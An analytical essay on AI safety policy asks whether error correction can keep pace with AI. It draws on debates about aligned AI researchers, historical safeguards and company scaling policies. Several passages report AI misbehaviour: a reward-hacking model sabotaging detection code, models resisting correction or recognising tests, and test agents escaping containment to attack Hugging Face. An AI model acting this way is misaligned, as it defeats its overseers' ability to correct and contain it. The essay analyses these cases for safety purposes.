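Correcting errors stops working when an error can't be repaired before the damage becomes permanent, even if everyone recognises it. Anton Leicht, in *send them in*, writes that he has always favoured muddling through in AI policy, but that government isn't equipped for the present pace. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow about 11-fold in the two years a law might take to draft and pass. At the doubling time of four months that Anthropic reported in June 2026, it would grow 64-fold. MIRI adds that switching off the leading systems will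 become steadily more expensive as economies come to depend on AI, which is a faster version of Collingridge's dilemma.

One possible answer is to use AI to find and repair errors as quickly as AI produces them. Joe Rogero, one of the critics of existing safety frameworks quoted above, wrote a sequence of posts called *Against Muddling Through* (2025) largely to argue that this won't work. His central claim, made in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, is that an AI able to do alignment research better than human experts will have to be good at understanding what drives minds and at resolving conflicts between aims. It will apply that skill to itself, notice if its aims differ from its developers', and question why it should help build a successor that doesn't share its aims. He argues that a weaker AI won't have this problem, but it will be stumped by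 alignment just as people are, or will lead them confidently in the wrong direction.

Rogero is more than 90% sure that any AI clever enough to solve alignment will be clever enough to ask why it should. He gives companies a 2% chance of finding and holding a "sweet spot" where an AI can solve alignment without noticing and acting on its own misalignment.

Two researchers at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when their aims are in doubt, answered him. Buck Shlegeris wrote that he doesn't imagine AIs that are unaware of their misalignment, but hopes to get useful work out of them anyway, under supervision and restrictions that make sabotage difficult. Ryan Greenblatt questioned why the AI must be misaligned at all. He agreed that misaligned systems would be dangerous and would often come to understand their own motives. But he thought that AI only just capable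 of taking over the research might be much easier to align than a superintelligence, and might turn out not to scheme against people, either by default or after dedicated effort.

Rogero replied that anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need its help. But he and Greenblatt meant different things by alignment, and the reply assumes it is a single problem with a single solution. Rogero meant an AI whose considered aims match humanity's extrapolated volition. Greenblatt meant an AI that, in practice, reliably pursues what its developers intend while it does safety research for them. A person can be a trustworthy employee without sharing all of the employer's values, so Greenblatt's standard is easier to meet, and an AI that meets it could still help with the harder one. Their remaining disagreement is factual. Rogero thinks partial alignment gives almost no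 protection once an AI is capable enough, and Greenblatt thinks it gives a good deal.

### Can a roughly aligned system repair itself?

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives a reason for Greenblatt's view. A corrigible AI helps its overseers find out whether they built it correctly, keeps them informed and lets them fix it. Christiano argued that an AI that starts out corrigible will tend to become more so, because it will help people notice where it falls short. He compared this to a broad basin, where a ball that lands anywhere inside rolls towards the bottom. If he is right, developers don't have to make an AI perfectly corrigible from the start.

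In a toy model, a misalignment of 1 marks the basin's edge, and each generation's misalignment is the square of the last one's. If the first AI starts at 0.9, misalignment falls to 0.81, then 0.66, and reaches 0.03 after five generations. If it starts at 1.1, misalignment grows to 1.21, then 1.46, and reaches 21 after five generations. A developer might be unable to tell these starting points apart, so Christiano's idea helps only if the basin is wide compared with the errors people make in measuring alignment. Rogero in effect thinks the basin has almost no width.

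*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. The model then misbehaved in ways that nobody had taught it. When asked to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary training with human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but much of the problem remained when it acted on its own. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. A small fault can evidently grow, as Rogero fears. But human researchers found and repaired this one, in a model too weak to stop them, so the result doesn't show that a stronger model would help correct such faults.

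Simon Lermen, another commenter on Rogero's post, compared alignment to an excavation. If the ground is sand all the way down, enough competent digging will finish the job, and AI can do that digging. If there is bedrock under the sand, more of the same digging won't help, and he thought that more likely. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view but still doubts that an AI scientist will rescue everyone. It expects AI safety to require many layers of defence rather than a single brilliant insight, and it expects no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research by itself and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. Evidence from 2026 fits this view of the timing. Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's code while the company was already selling the model to the public, so AI helped with research and entered general use at the same time.

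### Errors that nobody in charge wants to correct

Rogero's sequence ends with the claims that laboratories lack the tools to change course and that docile, brilliant AI won't arrive before somebody solves alignment. He doesn't expect developers to be able to learn as they go once AI systems are improving themselves. Greenblatt had imagined a company that spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of takeover, which Rogero found fairly realistic. He also asked why anyone who devotes most of their effort to making AI more capable would expect to solve alignment first, if alignment is at least as hard.

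The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the submersible Titan to distinguish having a warning from being able to act on it. OceanGate, the company that used Titan to take tourists to the wreck of the Titanic, answered worries about the carbon-fibre hull by pointing to the sensors that monitored it. In 2022 the sensors recorded a loud bang and a lasting change in the strain on the hull. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull gave way and killed all five people on board. The error was visible for almost a year, and the company only had to stop diving to correct it, but those in charge didn't want to.

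An AI system may itself resist correction. MIRI argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and keeps that goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has reason to resist being fixed. Correcting it would then require overcoming the system's resistance as well as persuading a company to act. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* adds that systems with more powerful reasoning that people can't read are more likely to deceive their developers strategically. Developers can measure how much of that reasoning stays readable and, to some extent, choose how much does.

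In *Success without Dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky considered what might happen if people behave no better than this argument suggests. He assumed that the community working on AI takeover stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries, but still thought there was a better than 10% chance of avoiding takeover. AI of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy to align, and if it wasn't, some measures that take fairly little effort could help. Companies could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, with people checking a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could also attack their own systems hard before release to find weaknesses. Well-behaved AIs might then outnumber the others and help to patch security holes or convince governments that a threat was real. He expected all of this to look terrible from close up, as most successful human ventures do,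 but flawed safeguards may still prevent a disaster.

Karnofsky considered three objections to this picture: AI might outgrow its supervisors too quickly, even human-level AI might need dangerous ambitions, and a few hostile systems might defeat many friendly ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely, but any one of them might be enough on its own. If each has a 40% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are false is only 22%. That is still more than the 10% he claimed, and his practical conclusion that each additional modest measure improves the odds still holds.

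An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog turns this hope into a strategy called "putting up bumpers", after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would build many largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model, then go back and fix it. Independence matters a great deal because it determines how many misaligned models get past every check. Five independent checks that each catch 70% of misaligned models together miss about 1 in 400. If there is also a 5% chance that a model can recognise all five as tests and behave well until they are over, the system misses about 1 in 19. The finding that models notice tests is therefore more worrying for this strategy than any weakness in a single check.

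Correcting errors also requires developers to stop when a safeguard detects a problem. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, so a leading developer can stop, at least briefly, when a failure is obvious and outsiders complain about it. Many people in the industry don't think this is enough, and evidently don't believe their employers can yet correct course alone. Clark reported in 2026 that more than a thousand employees of the main Western AI companies had asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

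## How did earlier safeguards against catastrophe come about?

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, despite several close calls. They focused on threats that could kill thousands of people a year. They left out military technology, though they thought it almost certainly more dangerous. Both had worked for Lindblom at Yale, and they dedicated the book, first published in 1986, to him.

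Morone and Woodhouse accepted that many modern technologies are badly suited to ordinary trial and error, because people can't bear the errors or find out about them too late. Scientists needed about 25 years, for example, to gather persuasive evidence that the insecticide DDT was harmful. They therefore started out assuming that American regulators had botched the job, but found that the regulators had done much better.

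### Five American technologies

People mostly learned from their mistakes with toxic chemicals. Beekeepers began to lose bees soon after farmers took up chemical pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists tested whether spraying killed bees by enclosing a tree and its bees in a net and spraying as usual. Most of the bees died. By the 1890s, farm advisers were telling growers not to spray until the blossom was over. In 1925, a British family fell ill from arsenic on American apples. Britain threatened to ban American fruit, and the exporters cut the residues.

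Testing in advance came later. Since 1976, a company has had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. In the early years, the EPA rejected fewer than 0.4% of these chemicals outright. Morone and Woodhouse couldn't tell whether companies were holding back their worst products, whether dangerous chemicals were rarer than people had thought, or whether the EPA was missing them. More than 60,000 chemicals were already in use, and a committee could put at most 50 at a time on a priority list for testing.

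Nuclear regulators took precautions from the start instead of relying on ordinary trial and error. From 1947 a committee of scientists insisted on keeping reactors away from people. When General Electric wanted to build one near Schenectady, New York, its scientists offered to enclose it in a gas-tight steel sphere, and containment later became a standard requirement. But in 1966 power companies ordered reactors six times as powerful as any then running. Nobody could guarantee that containment would hold if the core of one melted, so regulators turned to preventing meltdowns, with wider safety margins and more back-up systems.

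In 1979 a maintenance mistake at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania cut off part of the cooling water. A valve then stuck open, but the instruments showed it closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned off the emergency supply. Part of the core appears to have melted. The containment building trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel, and people living within 50 miles received an average dose of less than 1% of their yearly dose from natural sources.

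Nobody had foreseen that sequence of errors, but the engineers who designed the building only had to know what they wanted it to keep in. This matters for designing safeguards in advance, because preventing a meltdown requires engineers to think of every route to one, while a strong enough building works whatever the route.

Morone and Woodhouse's best example was recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg proposed to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared the experiment could start an epidemic, and he cancelled it. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked researchers to put off the riskiest work. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that banned six kinds of experiment.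 For the others, it required secure laboratories and, where necessary, bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

Researchers then tested the danger. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the standard laboratory bacteria, and the bacteria all died within days. In another experiment, scientists tried to make something harmful by putting the DNA of a virus into bacteria, which they gave to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules four times between 1978 and 1982, by which time it no longer banned any category of experiment. Critics suspected scientists of playing down the risks to escape regulation, but Morone and Woodhouse didn't find this persuasive.

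Scientists used theory to identify threats to the atmosphere before any harm was visible. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 but allowed other uses to continue while research went on. Its only response to the greenhouse effect was research, because cutting fossil fuel use would have cost far more than giving up spray cans.

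Morone and Woodhouse drew a general method from these cases. Regulators should protect against the worst outcome, and err on the side of caution when they don't know how bad it could be. They should then reduce their uncertainty by testing and by learning from experience, starting with the most important risks, and tighten or loosen the precautions as they learn. On this account, muddling through is the right method for most of the work, but someone first has to change the problem so that trial and error is safe.

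Luck could also explain part of the record. A technology with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 36% chance of causing none in 20 years, and American power reactors had been running for only slightly longer than that.

### Bhopal, Chernobyl and the years since

In December 1984 a pesticide ingredient leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing several thousand people and injuring nearly 200,000. Morone and Woodhouse called it the worst civilian technological disaster in history, but it wasn't in their sample, which covered only the United States. The company was American, however, and the plant had several of the protections they recommended. It had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn off what was left. On the night of the leak the refrigeration was off, the flare was disconnected and the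 scrubber couldn't cope.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. It had no containment building of the American kind, and the operators had turned off the emergency cooling for a test. Lowrance's *And Grappling With Its Risks* reviewed the book with both disasters and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in mind.

These disasters rule out any general claim that industrial societies know how to avoid catastrophe. They are weaker evidence against Morone and Woodhouse's explanation, because important protections were missing or out of use in both places. But they show that a safeguard needs more than a good design. Somebody has to pay for it and keep it running through years when nothing happens, and a study of one country can't explain why some owners do this and others don't. Both disasters also left plenty of people able to learn from them. The United States passed a law in 1986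 that made chemical plants tell their neighbours what they stored, and Soviet engineers modified their other reactors of the Chernobyl type.

The five American cases have turned out very differently since 1986.

- **Toxic chemicals:** The older chemicals remained the weak point. A court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, and Congress didn't strengthen the law until 2016. Companies had sold the long-lasting compounds known as PFAS since the 1940s, and researchers later found them in the blood of nearly all Americans. The EPA set no national limits for them in drinking water until 2024.
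- **Nuclear power:** No American power reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island, although inspectors later discovered that about half the core there had melted. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, one tsunami knocked out most of the back-up generators together, and three cores melted. Morone and Woodhouse had described the worry that supposedly independent safety systems might all fail at once.
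- **Recombinant DNA:** The epidemic of altered bacteria never came. The argument started again in 2011, when two teams made bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, and the American government stopped funding some work of this kind from 2014 to 2017.
- **Ozone:** In 1983 the National Research Council expected CFCs to destroy only 2 to 4% of the world's ozone eventually, and the scare seemed to be passing. Two years later, British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The computer models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds.
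- **Greenhouse effect:** Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have nearly doubled, and 2024 was probably the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Morone and Woodhouse had suspected that action would be very difficult, partly because some regions expected to benefit from warming.

The gene-splicing rules worked well in a field where a few laboratories could contain the danger and test it. Safeguards have a poor record on chemicals and carbon dioxide, where the harm builds up slowly and millions of people profit from the activity that causes it. Governments did deal with ozone depletion, even though the harm was slow and global.

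### How the Montreal Protocol tightened

In January 1987, a Christian Science Monitor review, *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, raised the question of how nations would work together to control a hazard that crosses borders. Governments answered that question for ozone when they met in Montreal from 14 to 16 September that year, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). They agreed to limit five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

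*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* began with a freeze on CFCs at 1986 levels, followed by cuts to 80% and then 50% of those levels. Its terms show clear signs of bargaining. An earlier draft from the United Nations' environment programme left open whether countries would have eight or ten years to reach 50%, and the final date fell nine and a half years after the treaty took effect. Countries that were already building CFC factories could count some of the future output as if they had produced it in 1986. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could wait ten years longer.

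A 50% cut wasn't enough to stop CFCs from building up, because they can stay in the atmosphere for around a century. Suppose 1% of the gas in the atmosphere breaks down each year while factories and leaking refrigerators add 5%. If emissions halve, they still add 2.5%, so the total keeps growing. Emissions would have to fall by 80% to hold the total steady, and by more to reduce it.

However, the negotiators had also agreed on how to change the limits. Expert panels had to review the science at least every four years, starting in 1990, and after each review the member countries could adjust the limits. They had to try for consensus first, but if that failed, two thirds of the countries voting could decide, provided they accounted for at least half of total consumption. The decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it.

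The planned 50% cut would go ahead unless two thirds of the countries voting, accounting for two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise, according to the treaty text in FCDO (1990), the British foreign ministry's treaty collection. The earlier draft had required only half of consumption. The final treaty therefore made it easier for large users of CFCs to agree on stricter limits than to cancel the cut they had already accepted.

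The limits for developed countries changed quickly:

| Meeting | CFC consumption allowed, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, none from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, none from 1996 |

The London text, reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, already included a 1992 review aimed at speeding up the phase-out again. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen changes bound all members and took effect on 22 September 1993, less than a year after the meeting. Developing countries had to stop using CFCs by 2010. Adding a new chemical was slower because it required a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

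Several things helped the world phase out CFCs. Soon after the Montreal meeting, aircraft measurements confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they found substitutes sooner than they expected. Richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch.

Corrections continued after the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

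Nobody in 1987 had agreed on the ban that eventually worked, and governments reached it by a series of steps, so the commenter who argued with Arnold could reasonably claim this as a success for muddling through. But those steps worked as well as they did because the negotiators had settled in advance who could change the limits, when they had to look at the evidence, and what would happen if they couldn't agree. Ozone loss also raises the rate of skin cancer over decades and partly reverses when emissions stop, so an inadequate first treaty did harm but left time to correct it.

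### Constitutions

The Montreal Protocol needs to last for several decades. Constitutions are a better comparison for a permanent safeguard, because people write them to control power indefinitely, including the power of rulers who haven't been born yet.

National constitutions usually don't last long. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, studied more than 900 written since 1789 and found that only half last more than 19 years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an earlier paper from the same project, put the mean at 17 years. If the risk of ending were the same every year, a median of 19 years would imply a yearly risk of about 3.6%. At that rate, fewer than 3 in 100 constitutions would last 100 years. A 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years would require an average yearly risk of about 1 in 9,500.

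The end of a constitution need not be a disaster, since a country may replace a bad one with a better one. The figures also measure only how long written rules survive, and many rules protect nobody while in force. But they give little reason to expect a document to bind people for centuries simply because its drafters meant it to.

Design makes some difference to how long a constitution lasts. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) identifies three features that help. If many groups take part in writing and adopting a constitution, more people have a reason to defend it. If it is detailed, people can more easily tell when somebody breaks it. If it is fairly easy to amend, people can fix a fault without throwing out the whole document.

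Norway is a good example of the last of these. An assembly wrote its constitution in about five weeks in the spring of 1814, after Denmark had been forced to give the country up to Sweden. The original text banned Jews from entering the kingdom, and parliament removed the ban in 1851. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reported that Ginsburg and Melton thought this flexibility was the constitution's best feature, and that they counted only 14 of about 900 constitutions that had reached 100 years. Most of the others were written too recently to have reached that age.

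The US Constitution could be amended, but the framers made this difficult, and they ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. It took a civil war to abolish slavery, in 1865. A procedure for correcting errors is therefore not enough if the people who benefit from an error can block the procedure.

The evidence for flexibility has limits. Countries where rival parties trust each other may find it easier both to agree on amendments and to keep a constitution, so trust may explain some of the benefit credited to flexibility. A constitution can also last without amendments. Japan's, which American occupation officials drafted in about a week in 1946, went more than 75 years without one, although governments reinterpreted its ban on armed forces to allow a large military.

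Flexibility can also let a ruler remove a protection while keeping the rest of the document. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) treats the ambition of executives as a principal threat to constitutions. In 2018, China amended its constitution to abolish the president's two-term limit. Germany's eternity clause is meant to prevent this kind of danger, which is why someone might want the most important parts of a safeguard to be hard to change, even if that means keeping some mistakes.

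In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), the philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster argued that people mostly write constitutions in a crisis, such as a revolution, a defeat in war or the collapse of a regime. A constitution is supposed to last indefinitely, so the people writing it ought to be calm and impartial, with time to think. But in calm times few people see any need for a new one. By the time they do, fear and anger are high, and whoever has soldiers or popular support can push for rules that suit them.

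Elster's argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to design a safeguard carefully and in advance. The people best placed to think clearly about it will have trouble persuading others to adopt it, and a disaster that persuades everyone will leave less time for thought. Advance work can still give people options to choose from when a crisis prompts them to act. The Americans who drafted the constitution of 1787 met after an armed uprising in Massachusetts, but James Madison had spent months studying earlier confederations and arrived with a plan.

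Elkins and his co-authors found that wars and other shocks also make existing constitutions more likely to fall. A safeguard against AI would face the same difficulty if its hardest test came during an emergency that made people want to suspend the rules.

### The histories nobody can study

All these cases have something in common that makes them a biased sample. People are alive to study them.

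Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this bias in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly for natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. Scientists often estimate how frequently such events happen by counting them in the geological record. But a large enough recent event would have left no scientists to count it, so the record tends to show too few.

If a disaster strikes 500 of 1,000 inhabited planets and kills everyone on 450 of them, people will survive on the 500 planets it missed and the 50 others it struck. Survivors who look into their past will find a disaster on only 50 of these 550 planets, or about 9%, although the true rate was 50%. If the disaster always kills everyone on the planets it strikes, no survivors will find one in their past, whether it strikes one planet in a thousand or 999.

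The bias is stronger for deadlier events. It barely affects the lessons from Bhopal, the ozone layer or constitutions, because such failures leave almost everyone alive to record them. For extinction, the absence of past cases is much weaker evidence of safety. The clean record Morone and Woodhouse describe can help show that people are good at managing dangers that kill thousands, but not that they would manage one that kills everybody.

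This conflicts with the suggestion, made in response to Thorstad, that long survival is evidence of low risk. An outsider who could watch all 1,000 planets would learn a lot from how many survived. But the people on one planet could never have observed their own extinction, and philosophers disagree about how much they can conclude from having survived.

Some evidence avoids this problem. Craters on the Moon record past impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived them, so astronomers can compare the Moon's record with Earth's. We have no similar record for technology because nobody has found another civilisation to compare with ours. Close calls are the best substitute, because people survive to describe them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it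 was a false alarm. To estimate the probability of nuclear war from this incident, researchers would need to know how many other officers would have made the same decision, and what their superiors would have done if they hadn't.

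## What has happened to AI safeguards written in advance?

AI has also had close calls, and some tested safeguards written in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI both published rules in 2023 for what they would do if their models became dangerous, and in 2024 the European Union passed a law whose duties take effect over several years. By the end of 2026, all three had come under serious strain.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

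Anthropic (2023) took the idea for its Responsible Scaling Policy from laboratories that take stricter precautions with deadlier germs. The policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a degree of capability with the precautions it requires. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. A model would count as ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

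Anthropic committed that if it became able to build stronger models before it could protect them properly, it would pause training or delay release until its precautions caught up. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Anthropic left the higher levels undefined on purpose, because it expected that anything it wrote about them in 2023 would soon be out of date. Instead, it promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before training any ASL-4 model, and so on. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had also settled a procedure first and the final limits later, but their procedure bound even the governments that voted against a change. Anthropic could change its policy without asking its competitors or any government.

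Anthropic's first move to a higher level of safeguards went as planned. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block content useful for making chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect that month, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

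Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

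Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. It doubted that one company could take the strictest precautions alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

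Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

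The news site Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he gave his personal view that many had seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", although the company had always been able to revise it. Anthropic had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

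Karnofsky's defence is fair, but accepting it means accepting much of the critics' case. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt mainly because rivals may carry on. If the company is also released from its promise when rivals carry on, the promise covers only the cases where stopping would have done it little harm. On the other hand, a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

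Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 in time, but nine months after switching on its ASL-3 safeguards, it still described the higher levels as largely undefined. It had revised the policy three times by then, so it may not have broken the wording in force, but a reader of the 2023 version would not have expected this. Revisions have since become more frequent, with the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listing four more between February and July 2026, about one every five weeks. Lindblom would approve of frequent correction, but it gives outsiders little time to check whether a company has kept to one version before the next replaces it.

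### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI followed Anthropic within three months with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a first version that it called a living document. It had four levels of risk, the highest being Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, sums up the old rule for a Critical model as no further training, and ideally a return to an earlier version.

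OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm inside the company or someone could steal it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

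OpenAI's rule for the Critical level was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them in 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. After a Critical finding, OpenAI therefore had to write the missing standard before continuing, but it no longer had to abandon the model.

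Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, found the new structure more sensible than the old one. But he objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI hadn't stated how much assurance its safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer.

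A model called Astra tested OpenAI's written safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls, while other work continued, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

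On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra workloads and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold, while smaller training runs were going ahead. OpenAI also said that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

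OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

It's hard to say whether the framework held. OpenAI stopped valuable work because of test results alone, without any accident involving Astra. But it never halted all development of the model. Smaller training runs continued while OpenAI worked out its stricter requirements, and it made the formal finding only when it could also declare the safeguards good enough. The framework requires extra safeguards as soon as OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical, but it's unclear whether development must also halt at that point. If it must, OpenAI fell short of its own rule. If the halt begins only with a formal finding, the rule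 never affected Astra, because by then OpenAI considered the missing standard met.

OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. On 1 September it assessed Astra against the 2025 criteria, missing its target of updating the framework first.

The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection might have caught the requests Astra didn't refuse. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted systems outside its task in 56% of runs when OpenAI turned off its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but models sometimes behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

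OpenAI also judges its own compliance. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### The EU's deadlines

The EU AI Act is a law, so companies can't rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, although legislators can. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. Legislators worked out most of those rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so an event that the first drafters didn't foresee strongly influenced even this safeguard.

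The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new law. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

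At least one company prepared for this before the enforcement date. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for such models and a similar law in California. The document is based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Safety frameworks of this kind had already served as a foundation for the EU Act and for laws in California and New York, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

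The Act's "high-risk" rules cover AI that helps to decide who gets a job or a loan, for example, and AI in products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Legislators have postponed the rules for the first group from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for the second from August 2027 to August 2028. They did so after European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and after many businesses had campaigned for more time. Digital rights groups objected that legislators were weakening protections before anyone had tried them.

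The delay is defensible, since a duty that nobody knows how to meet protects few people. But legislators could postpone the deadline again. The high-risk rules also deal mainly with unfair decisions and unsafe products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models matter more for preventing irreversible catastrophes, and it has held them for only four months.

### What followed the Hugging Face breach

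In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure. Its 2025 framework warned that models able to get around its containment or monitoring could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. But OpenAI explained in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every evaluation. It later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. As at Bhopal, the company had protections that could have helped but wasn't using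 them where the accident happened.

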